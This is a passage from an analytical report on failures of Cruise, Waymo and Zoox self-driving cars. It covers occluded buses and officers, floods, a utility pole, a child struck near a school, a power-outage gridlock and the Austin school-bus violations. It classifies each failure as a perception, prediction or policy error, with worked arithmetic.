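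A software release on 12 January 2023 introduced the error, 70 days before the crash. Cruise updated all its cars on 25 March, two days after the crash, and filed a recall covering 300 units on 3 April. It hasn't published what it changed. Its prediction software was a deep-learning model, at least by the time of Exponent's analysis later that year, so a trained network may have made the error. But a hand-written rule that linked the movements of the two sections could also have caused it. The quick repair is slight evidence for a hand-written rule, because a small code change usually takes less time than retraining and testing a network.

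Cruise called the problem exceptionally rare. Its cars encountered such buses every day and had no other collision of this kind in over a million driverless miles. Cruise said the crash required a particular combination of positions, speed and timing, including a bus that slowed within a few seconds of its front disappearing from view. That is plausible, but collisions are a poor measure of how often the software predicted a bus's movement from outdated information. It may have extrapolated the position of the hidden front every time a bus pulled out, which would do no harm as long as the bus kept moving.

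### Two collisions with one pickup

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was towing a backwards-facing pickup along the shared centre turn lane. The pickup was at an angle, partly in the travel lane to the right, and a Waymo robotaxi came up behind in that lane and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Neither robotaxi was carrying passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

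Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong forecast of the pickup's movement. The pickup's rearmost axle was steered to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle and never lined up behind the tow truck. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) calls this a "persistent orientation mismatch". Neither document states what the software forecast. It may have predicted that the pickup would swing into line behind the tow truck, as a trailer normally would, or it may have treated the pickup as an independent vehicle that would move in the direction it was facing. Either forecast could have put the pickup outside the robotaxi's path by the time the robotaxi reached it.

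The second collision makes a random fault very unlikely, because two different cars with the same software made the same mistake when they approached the same strange object. That fits the definition of a learned blind spot well, but the filings don't show whether a trained component made the forecast or how confident the system was. Because both collisions involved one pickup on one road, they also don't establish how the software would have handled other badly towed vehicles.

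The second collision came within minutes of the first, too soon for a software repair, which takes days even when a company treats it as urgent. Waymo began installing new software on 20 December 2023 and had updated every affected car by 12 January 2024. The recall, which covers 444 vehicles, followed in February. A temporary instruction to avoid that stretch of road might have been quick enough to prevent the second collision, but the recall report doesn't mention one.

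### The officer who was out of sight

In November 2026 Waymo recalled software because of how it responded to people directing traffic. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Waymo robotaxi obeyed an officer's directions, something then temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

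Rivers adds that the problem was a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The two accounts suggest that an officer signaled the car to stop, the car stopped, and it drove off when it could no longer detect the officer. If that is what happened, the system had detected the officer and recognized the signal, but wrongly treated the officer's disappearance as the end of the instruction. That would be a policy error if the software still listed the officer as present behind the obstruction, and a perception gap if it had dropped the officer from its list of objects.

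The collision behind this recall may be the Austin crash of May 2026, in which a Waymo robotaxi entered an intersection where police were directing traffic. The two descriptions are compatible, but in its Austin crash narrative Waymo mentions no obstruction and doesn't state that its car was following an officer's signal. Neither news account of the recall includes a date or place for the collision. The match is circumstantial unless the chronology in the recall report confirms it. If the events are the same, one of the four explanations for the Austin crash, that the system mistook the officers for ordinary pedestrians, becomes much less likely.

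Waymo says the update is meant to improve how its cars respond to manual commands at intersections. A better rule would be to keep obeying an officer's last instruction until the officer reappears, someone gives a new instruction, or the car has other evidence that the officer has gone, such as a view of the empty spot where they had been standing. Without that last condition, a car might wait indefinitely for an officer who had left. It isn't clear from the news accounts how Waymo handled this.

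### Whether one mechanism explains these failures

One possible explanation, which fits some of these cases much better than others, is that the system briefly interpreted the scene correctly and then switched to a more familiar interpretation. The explanation is appealing because trained software handles common situations best and might fall back on them when the evidence becomes unclear.

The case of the hidden officer fits this explanation best. An officer's signal overrides the normal rules of an intersection, and the car apparently returned to those rules when it could no longer detect the officer. This is an inference, since neither account describes what the software did in between. The same explanation may also fit Waymo's school-bus failures. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off too early, after a change in how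 the software made its predictions.

The Cruise pedestrian crash fits this pattern only partly. The system correctly detected a woman in the road, but later wrongly concluded that the car had been in an ordinary side impact. In between, it detected that the space was occupied without identifying what was there, and that uncertainty made the car brake. Much of the later error arose because the lidar's view of her was blocked, and the mislabelled map was unrelated to the system's changing interpretation.

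In the bus collision, the system was correct at first, then went wrong because it kept relying on what it had detected earlier. The pedestrian crash involved the opposite fault, in which the system too quickly discarded what it had detected. A longer memory for hidden objects might help a car that has lost track of a pedestrian or an officer, but it could make the bus error worse.

The towed pickup doesn't fit this pattern, because nothing in Waymo's account suggests that either car ever predicted its movement correctly. The software seems to have assumed that the pickup would move as vehicles usually do, and to have kept that assumption while the pickup, in full view, continued to move differently.

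Zoox's 2025 recall 25E037 fits the pattern of a road user being seen and then lost well. A car might set off without continuing to detect a person lying beside it, which is close to the Cruise case. The fit is less clear for 25E090, from the same year. One cause of the unnecessary lane crossings was that the system mislabelled double-parked vehicles, and Zoox doesn't report that the system had labelled them correctly beforehand. Grouping both recalls as "lost objects" would combine a tracking failure with a classification failure.

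This reading also does not prove that a failure was learned. In the Tempe crash, a written rule discarded the pedestrian's tracking history whenever her classification changed. A trained network that gave too little weight to earlier observations could produce a similar log. An outsider could tell the two apart only if the company explained how its software decides to drop an object, and none of these recall reports includes that explanation.

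In each of the collisions, the software kept too long to an assumption that is usually safe, for example that a bus which has just pulled out will keep going, or that a pedestrian who has left the lane will stay out of it. This looser version of the reading covers more of the cases, but it would fit almost any prediction error, so it is less useful for finding the next blind spot. Asking how long the software remembers an object it no longer detects, and what movement it assumes in the meantime, is more informative.

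In the Cruise crash, keeping a record of the pedestrian would not have been enough to predict where she might go. The system also needed to detect that the Nissan had hit her. If it had kept a record of her after that impact and predicted her position from her last estimated speed of 2.6 miles an hour, it would have predicted that she moved about 2 metres in the 1.7 seconds before she separated from the Nissan. At the Nissan's speed, she actually travelled about 16 metres. The system would have placed her near the crosswalk while she was landing in front of the Cruise car.

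## Hazards recognised but given too little weight

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and carried on. This looks like a policy error, and Waymo's recall report on the flood is one of the few public files to establish that a vehicle detected a hazard before choosing how to respond.

### Flood water on a fast road

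NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives Waymo's account of a recall covering 3,791 vehicles. Waymo writes that on higher-speed roads a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that may be too flooded to cross. That wording is enough to answer two of the eight coding questions: the system detected the water and gave it too little weight. The drop in speed supports this reading, since a car that had not detected the water would have been less likely to slow down. Waymo left the entry for the cause blank and named no city, but the car is almost certainly the one that Claims Journal (2026) reported entering a flooded lane in San Antonio and ending up in a creek.

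To see how a car might slow and not stop, suppose the planner compares two risks. Let p be the system's estimate of the probability that the water is impassable, C_w the cost of driving into impassable water, and C_s the cost of stopping in the lane. Driving on looks better whenever

p × C_w < C_s

Stopping on a fast road is dangerous because another car may hit the robotaxi from behind, so C_s rises with the speed of the traffic. That could explain why Waymo describes the defect as limited to faster roads. Another possible explanation is that the car had less time to judge the water at higher speeds. A comfortable stop from 40 miles an hour on a wet road takes about 84 metres, according to the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use. Waymo's planner is a trained network and may not calculate C_s explicitly, but its choices still imply how much weight it gives each risk.

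Waymo narrowed the operating scope of its whole fleet the same day. It added weather limits and changed its maps to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This interim remedy changed neither how the software detects water nor how it responds, so it does not show which was at fault. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the actual remedy.

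Nine days later the weather limits failed in Atlanta. A storm flooded streets before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory, one of the inputs to Waymo's weather monitoring. One car needed recovery and "a handful" of others got stuck for a while, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The newspaper's videographer, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in a Waymo that got stuck three times. The car tried to pull over in a flooded church car park, then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge it took the right-hand lane, although other cars were getting through more easily in shallower water on the left.

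If Knudsen's account is right, her car entered the water at normal speed, and nothing suggests that it had detected the water. This differs from the behaviour in the recall report, so "perception gap, inferred" is the better code for that part of her trip. The car's choice of lane under the bridge could reflect either a failure to detect the water or too little weight given to it. Waymo later promised to improve its cars' ability to "detect and avoid" flash floods, so it evidently regards detection as part of the problem. It did not answer AJC's question about water from other causes, such as a burst main, which no weather alert would cover.

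Waymo halted service in five cities over the flood risk, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. It had resumed service in Atlanta by the end of May. A personal injury lawyer called the return premature in AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). She has an obvious interest, but Waymo had not yet announced a permanent repair.

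By November some cars were making the opposite mistake. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that during a storm in San Francisco on 18 November, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car had pulled over about ten times in 90 minutes. It isn't clear whether Waymo had changed the software by then. The recall concerned only faster roads, and the cars may already have been stopping for any water they detected on slower ones.

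Waymo suspended service for the rest of that day. On 23 November it paused service in San Francisco again, this time in advance, because of expected rain and exceptionally high tides (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides*, 2026). Seven months after the recall, Waymo's main protection against floods was still to keep its cars off the road, and it does not appear to have filed a final remedy.

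### A utility pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car in Phoenix, on its way to collect a passenger, pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 miles an hour. The alley's poles stood level with the road surface instead of on a kerb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles, as The Robot Report described. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), it lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

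1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
4. Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't define "damage score", but it is presumably an estimate of the harm a collision with the object would do. A robotaxi needs such an estimate, or it would brake as hard for a drifting plastic bag as for a concrete block. The risk of hitting an object is roughly the probability of contact multiplied by the damage. If the estimated damage is close to zero, so is the estimated risk, and the car's software will give almost no weight to steering around the object, even if it has detected the object with certainty.

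On video, a car that detects a pole but gives it too low a damage score looks the same as one that never detected it. Low damage scores may also have caused some of Waymo's collisions with chains, since the crash narrative would be the same whether the system scored the chain too low or never detected it.

The pole crash is harder to categorise than the flood because the wrong value came from perception but represents a judgement about how much a collision matters. Koopman argued in Safe Autonomy's *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) that the system correctly classified the object as a utility pole, and that a setting somewhere in the software marked all utility poles as acceptable to hit. That would be a policy error that someone wrote into the software. But he presents the mechanism as speculation, and the recall report doesn't state how the system had classified the pole. If a trained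 network scored each object by its appearance and mistook this one for something flimsy, the failure was closer to misidentification. The scores of a few hundred other poles in Waymo's logs would probably show which happened, because a single wrong setting would give every wooden pole the same low score, while a trained network's scores would vary with the pole and the light.

Koopman also writes that there was no mapping error and that the map change was only a workaround. The recall report is less consistent with this. In it, Waymo describes the map work as ensuring that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, so some of the map apparently did not meet them before.

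All four conditions had to hold, so correcting any one of them would have prevented the crash, and even a rubbish bin beside the pole might have been enough. The need for all four also helps explain how the fault could go unnoticed, since a car driving down the middle of the alley would pass every pole safely whatever the poles' scores. Waymo repaired both the software and the map, and all affected cars had both updates by 6 June. The new road edges are a useful backup because they keep the car away from wrongly scored poles, but only where Waymo has drawn them.

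### The child in Santa Monica

The flood and the pole were already in the car's path as it approached. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit a child whom its sensors apparently could not detect until moments before the collision, and the dispute is about whether the car should have been driving more slowly.

The fullest neutral account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, the robotaxi dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, turned left and drove north on 24th Street with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queueing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and ran across the road from behind the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 miles an hour, braked but hit her near its front right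 headlight. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the robotaxi to pull over.

(NHTSA's description differs slightly. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the summary that opened investigation PE26001, the girl ran from behind a "double parked" SUV. The NTSB cites video from the school and from the car, so its version, a queue, is probably the better one.)

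Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and cut the car's speed to under 6 miles an hour before contact. Waymo estimates from its model that a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. Waymo says this difference demonstrates its system's safety benefit.

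The comparison gives an estimate of the difference in reaction time. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between the squares of the two speeds. That difference is 17² − 6² = 253 for the robotaxi and 17² − 14² = 93 for the modelled human, if the human also starts at 17 miles an hour. The human therefore brakes over only about 37% of the robotaxi's braking distance. Assuming hard braking of 8 m/s², the human starts braking about 2 metres later, which is a quarter of a second at 17 miles an hour. A computer could quite plausibly react that much faster than an attentive person.

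But if the modelled human starts at the robotaxi's speed, the model can't show whether that speed was sensible. Koopman, who has made this objection most persistently, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that calling such a crash unavoidable ignores how a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risk in the surroundings. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver would have slowed down amid the school drop-off or taken another route. He also said that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* likewise distinguishes a driver who is always attentive from one who slows down before any child appears.

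Small differences in speed clearly mattered in this collision. By the same arithmetic, a car that started braking at just under 16 miles an hour, at the same point and equally hard, would have stopped before reaching her (the square root of 253 is about 15.9). A slightly slower car might also have missed her without stopping, because she had crossed most of the car's width from the left when its front right corner hit her. Both of Waymo's speeds are approximate, and the margin is thin.

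The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably breaking the lower limit moments earlier, but that doesn't follow from the published figures. If the car braked at 8 m/s², it began about 3 metres before impact, some 9 metres after the 15 mph limit ended. It could have gone from 15 to 17 mph over those 9 metres with a gentle acceleration of 0.7 m/s². The car's speed log would show whether it was speeding in the school zone.

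The car's driving can also be reasonably defended. At the crash site it was driving 8 miles an hour below the limit. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco points out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to speed limits that many human drivers ignore near schools, and that a faster collision would have been much worse. The robotaxi may well have been among the safer vehicles that pass that school each morning. Koopman's standard is stricter and better suited to finding a blind spot, because the software could have used evidence available at the scene. The car had just stopped in front of the school, and NHTSA notes that other children and a crossing guard were nearby.

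If the girl was hidden until she ran out, the remaining question is whether the car gave enough weight to the possibility of a child behind the queue. Any failure to do so would be coded as a policy error. Waymo is so far the only source for the claim that the car detected her immediately. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that the company should release its video, which could help check that claim.

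Neither agency has determined whether the car was driving too fast. NHTSA opened investigation PE26001 on 28 January to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", how the system is meant to behave around schools, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB published preliminary facts on 3 March but gave no probable cause. Until one of them reaches a conclusion, the right entry is "policy error, alleged".

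### Too much caution in a power cut

A system can also give a hazard too much weight. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars began stopping at traffic lights that had gone dark.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but a car can send remote assistance a request to confirm that it should proceed. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but with so many lights out at once, the requests arrived faster than agents could answer them, and cars waited in the road. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

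Such a queue stays short only if agents can answer requests as fast as they arrive. Suppose each check takes a minute (an invented figure, like the request rates that follow). Waymo's 70 or so agents can then answer 70 requests a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, most cars get an answer quickly. If 90 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour 600 requests are waiting and a new one waits almost nine minutes for an agent. A modest increase in requests can therefore lengthen a short pause enough to block an intersection. The Voice of San Francisco's report on a March 2026 city hearing describes a similar sequence, in which the cars coped well early in the blackout but the checks overloaded remote assistance as the evening went on.

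*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, suggests that such jams may be hard to clear if the system and its remote agents treat each car as independent, because one car may have to move before another can.

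Asking an agent makes sense for one car on one evening, because it takes a few seconds and driving wrongly into an intersection could kill someone. The mistake was to treat the wait as minor when hundreds of other cars might be waiting for the same agents. This was a policy error, because the software or its designers had set the penalty for stopping (C_s in the flood example) too low for a city-wide outage.

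Waymo fixed this by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". That should reduce the number of confirmation requests, but it also gives humans fewer chances to catch the cars' mistakes. Human confirmation can fail too, as it did in the Austin school-bus case, when the agent gave the wrong answer.

### When a policy error hides a perception error

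A serious objection to the label "policy error" is that the fault may lie in perception. A system that is unsure what it has detected will compromise, for example by slowing down without stopping. The flooded car's planner may therefore have behaved sensibly given a poor estimate of the water. The dark traffic lights raise the same doubt, because a car may ask for confirmation when it can't tell a signal with no power from one it is failing to read.

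The inequality from the flood example shows why behaviour alone can't settle this. Suppose a planner treats impassable water as only 1.5 times as bad as stopping in the lane. It will drive on even if perception puts the probability of impassable water at 60%, since 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, which is less than 1. Now suppose another planner treats the water as 100 times as bad. It will also drive on if perception puts the probability at 0.5%, since 0.005 × 100 = 0.5. Both cars enter the same flood, and only the first has made a policy error. (The figures are invented.)

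Several kinds of evidence would separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | Points to a perception gap | Points to a policy error |
|---|---|---|
| The system's estimate of the hazard over time | Low, late or unstable | High while the car could still stop |
| A rerun with perfect perception and the same planner | The car stops | The car still drives on |
| A rerun with the recorded perception and corrected weights | The car still drives on | The car stops |
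| Other encounters with the same hazard | The response improves when the hazard is easier to detect | The response is weak even when the hazard is obvious |
| The repair | Engineers retrained or replaced a detector | Engineers changed a weight, threshold or priority |

In a middle case, perception might estimate only a 5% chance of losing control in water that is plainly too deep, and the planner might also give that risk too little weight. The coder should record both errors. Perception's uncertainty doesn't excuse the planner, because even a 5% chance of losing control in flood water is a good reason to stop, or at least to ask for help.

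Outsiders can sometimes use the repair to judge whether the software failed to recognise a hazard or recognised it but gave it too little weight. Waymo's school-bus recall is easier to classify because Waymo wrote that the new software no longer prioritises moving out of other vehicles' way, which describes a changed priority. Waymo's filing on freeway work zones names both wrong priorities and a failure to recognise the zone, so it supports both classifications.

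The best available code for the flood is "policy error, stated by the company". It is uncertain because Waymo's phrase "potentially untraversable" could reflect a low estimate by the system or just careful drafting. A recording of that estimate over the last 84 metres before the water would show which. A request for remote assistance would also help, because it leaves a timed record of what the system was uncertain about, but the flood recall report doesn't mention whether the car sent one.

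## School buses: one failure followed from first event to federal query

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus while children were getting off. Waymo changed its software that November, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. A year later NHTSA was still asking why. The case has produced almost every kind of public record, so it is useful for practising the whole method.

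### The Atlanta event

NHTSA described the manoeuvre when it opened investigation PE25013 on 17 October. The robotaxi, with no human operator on board, approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered briefly right to avoid the corner of the bus and turned left across its front. As it turned, it passed the crossing control arm (a bar that swings out from the front of the bus to keep children from walking too close), near students who were getting off. It then drove away along the left side of the bus, passing the stop arm, a stop sign that folds out from the driver's side.

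Waymo said the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (TechCrunch, December 2025). That is plausible for when the car stopped, because the stop arm was on the far side of the bus. It is less convincing for the rest of the manoeuvre, because the car then drove across the front of the bus, and school buses have red lights there too. Even without seeing the signals, a careful driver would wait before going around a stopped school bus.

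It isn't clear whether the Atlanta event is the first one in recall report 25E084. Waymo dates its first known case to the same day, but describes a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour and then proceeded, and says its own field monitoring found the event. NHTSA, which learned of the Atlanta event from the media, describes a car that stopped. A blocked view also doesn't fit the mechanism in the recall report, so it is safer to code the Atlanta event separately, as "cannot be determined".

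### A new forecast and an old priority

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. For example, a robotaxi should move if it is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out. This feature was already in the software, and Waymo says it had not caused this behaviour at school buses. Waymo then changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, in a release dated 20 August 2025 that it deployed widely in mid-September.

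From then on, a robotaxi could detect a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, stop or begin to stop, and then wrongly classify itself as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to clear the way, passing the bus while children might be crossing.

Perception worked in this sequence. The car was yielding to the bus, so it had detected the bus and very probably its signals. The first error was in prediction. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a school bus with its stop arm out isn't about to move. The car therefore had no reason to move for it. The software then prioritized moving aside over staying stopped, which turned the wrong prediction into a traffic violation. The failure is best coded as a prediction error followed by a policy error, both stated by the company.

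Both stages pass the counterfactual test. The car would have had no reason to move if its forecast had been correct, and a correct ranking would have kept it stopped even if it wrongly concluded that it was in the way. Waymo describes its remedy as a change to the ranking and doesn't mention changing the prediction method. If that method is unchanged, Waymo's cars may still misjudge what a stopped bus is about to do, but the new ranking would keep the mistake from affecting their driving. That would be a sensible repair, because the car should stay stopped whatever it forecasts, but it would leave the source fault in place.

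The old priority had caused no harm at school buses only because nothing triggered it there. Engineers who tested the new prediction method by itself could have found that it forecast traffic better than before, so this kind of fault is hard to catch before release.

It is less clear whether the fault was learned. Waymo uses trained models for prediction, so the bad forecasts probably came from training. But Waymo left the entry for the cause blank, and the priority could be a written rule or something the planner learned.

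Koopman doesn't accept Waymo's explanation. He writes that many of the videos show no visible stop or even slowing, that at least one car stopped only when it was almost past the bus, and that the cars that stopped and then went generally didn't move as if to unblock anything. A simpler explanation is that some of the cars had a different fault. Waymo's wording covers cars that were "stopped or stopping", so it could include a car that had only begun to slow, and the software might have made its error before the slowing was visible, but that would be a strained reading of many of the videos.

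### Twelve citations and nineteen violations

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | First day of school in Austin, Texas, where buses carry cameras |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the affected software widely |
| 22 September | Atlanta event; first case in Waymo's recall report |
| 25 September to 14 November | Period of the 12 citations that Waymo links to the defect |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens PE25013 |
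| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a hotfix (an urgent update outside the normal schedule) |
| 5 to 17 November | The hotfix reaches all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving at school hours |
| 1 December | A Waymo car passes another Austin bus |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084 |
| 12 January 2026 | A remote assistance agent gives a wrong answer in Austin |
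| 25 March | A Waymo car passes another Austin bus |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 |

None of the Austin district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo car, but the news from Atlanta prompted the district to review video from its stop-arm cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, which is about 1.5 a week.

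Waymo attributes 12 citations to this defect. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the district's violations are not in that count. Some of those may have happened before the affected software reached most cars, and Waymo may have attributed others to a different cause or not yet received the citations.

Waymo's own wording is further evidence of an older problem. The company writes that its engineers found the defect while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the stop arm out, which suggests that some cars were already doing this before the increase. The new prediction method probably made an existing problem worse.

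On 20 November the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025). They complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November to assure them that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law.

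Those five violations are weak evidence that the hotfix failed. The district's videos end on 14 November, three days before the last cars received the update, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. The district could hardly have known that, given what Waymo had told it.

Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and "respectfully declined to stop operating", according to the district's police chief, whom Koopman quotes. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would pause service, whether it had fixed the software and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later. The recall report's chronology omits the email, the district's letter and the investigation NHTSA had opened in October, so someone who read only that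 report would think Waymo had acted without outside pressure.

When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it again said it would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). The first clear evidence against the fix had come on 1 December, when a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus two weeks after the last car received the update; the district told reporters that the changes had not resolved the issue (FOX Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). By mid-January the district had counted 24 illegal passes (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

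### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's main defence was that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, repeated this in January and noted that none of the incidents had involved a collision. Human drivers pass school buses too. Education Week (2026) found that some of the videos show them doing so alongside the robotaxis, and Austin's school police told reporters they had issued more than 7,000 violations.

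Koopman argues that human drivers have the better record. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars, while he estimates that roughly 1% of human drivers were caught. This comparison overstates the gap, because a robotaxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car. NHTSA's figures for autumn 2025 show that Waymo's cars averaged about 1,000 miles a week each, perhaps four times as many as an ordinary American car. Adjusting for that would reduce the difference from twelvefold to about threefold. That figure is also rough, because nobody has published how many miles either robotaxis or human drivers covered near school buses during school hours.

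The police also said that about 98% of drivers ticketed that semester did not receive a second ticket. Koopman takes this to mean that people are easier to correct than the robotaxis. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the same software drove all 200 cars and so had far more chances to repeat the offence than any one person. But Waymo can correct all its cars at once, which police can't do with human drivers, and its cars were still passing buses after it had tried to fix the problem.

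Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a better measure, but Waymo's number of encounters isn't public. The count of violations is also incomplete, because most buses in most cities have no camera to record robotaxis. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses, but the recall report doesn't include those figures.

Koopman's stronger argument, which doesn't depend on the comparison, is that once Waymo knew its cars were mishandling stopped school buses, it should have treated such buses as outside its operating scope until it had a proven fix. Waymo could have done this without taking its cars off the road for eight hours a day. It could have routed cars away from scheduled bus stops, put safety drivers in cars near schools, or had its cars wait for any stopped school bus, regardless of its lights. Each option would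 have taken some time or money, but much less than meeting the district's demand.

### What happened on 12 January

At about 7:55 on a clear morning, an empty Waymo car was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what happened next.

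The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and so did the vehicle behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including the Waymo, and the other five were presumably driven by people.

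The eight coding questions show how different this event is from the one in the recall report.

| Question | Behaviour in recall 25E084 | Austin, 12 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could the sensors register the bus? | Yes, inferred | Yes, inferred |
| 2. Did the system detect it? | Yes, stated | Yes, inferred |
| 3. Did it identify the bus and its signals? | Yes, inferred | Unsure, since it asked |
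| 4. Did it keep track of the bus? | Yes, inferred | Yes, inferred |
| 5. Did it forecast movement correctly? | No, stated | Cannot be determined |
| 6. Did it give the hazard enough weight? | No, stated | No, inferred |
| 7. Did the car carry out the chosen action? | Yes, inferred | Yes, inferred |
| 8. Did a human answer change the outcome? | Cannot be determined | Yes, stated by the NTSB |

The January event doesn't meet the definition of a learned blind spot, because the system signaled that it was unsure. It stopped and sent a sensible query, but the safeguard failed when the answer came back wrong. The hotfix had changed how the software ranks two goals, and its description includes no protection against a wrong answer.

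### How much a human "No" should count for

The NTSB hasn't said publicly why the agent answered "No". The question combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. The agent may have had a poor view, or may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. If the agent was looking at a still image, the flashing lights could have been dark at that instant, although the stop arms should have been visible unless another vehicle hid them.

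Whatever the reason, the car moved off on the strength of one word. How much that word should have counted depends on how likely the car thought it was that the signals were active. Let p be that probability before it asks, and e the share of questions that agents get wrong, the same for buses with active signals and for everything else. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active after all is

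p·e / (p·e + (1 − p)(1 − e))

Suppose agents are wrong once in 50 answers, so e = 0.02 (an invented figure). If the car's initial estimate is 50%, a "No" lowers it to 2%. An initial estimate of 90% falls to about 16%, which is far too high for driving past a bus that may be loading children, and one of 99% falls only to 67%. A car whose initial estimate is near 100% should therefore keep waiting even when a fairly reliable human answers "No".

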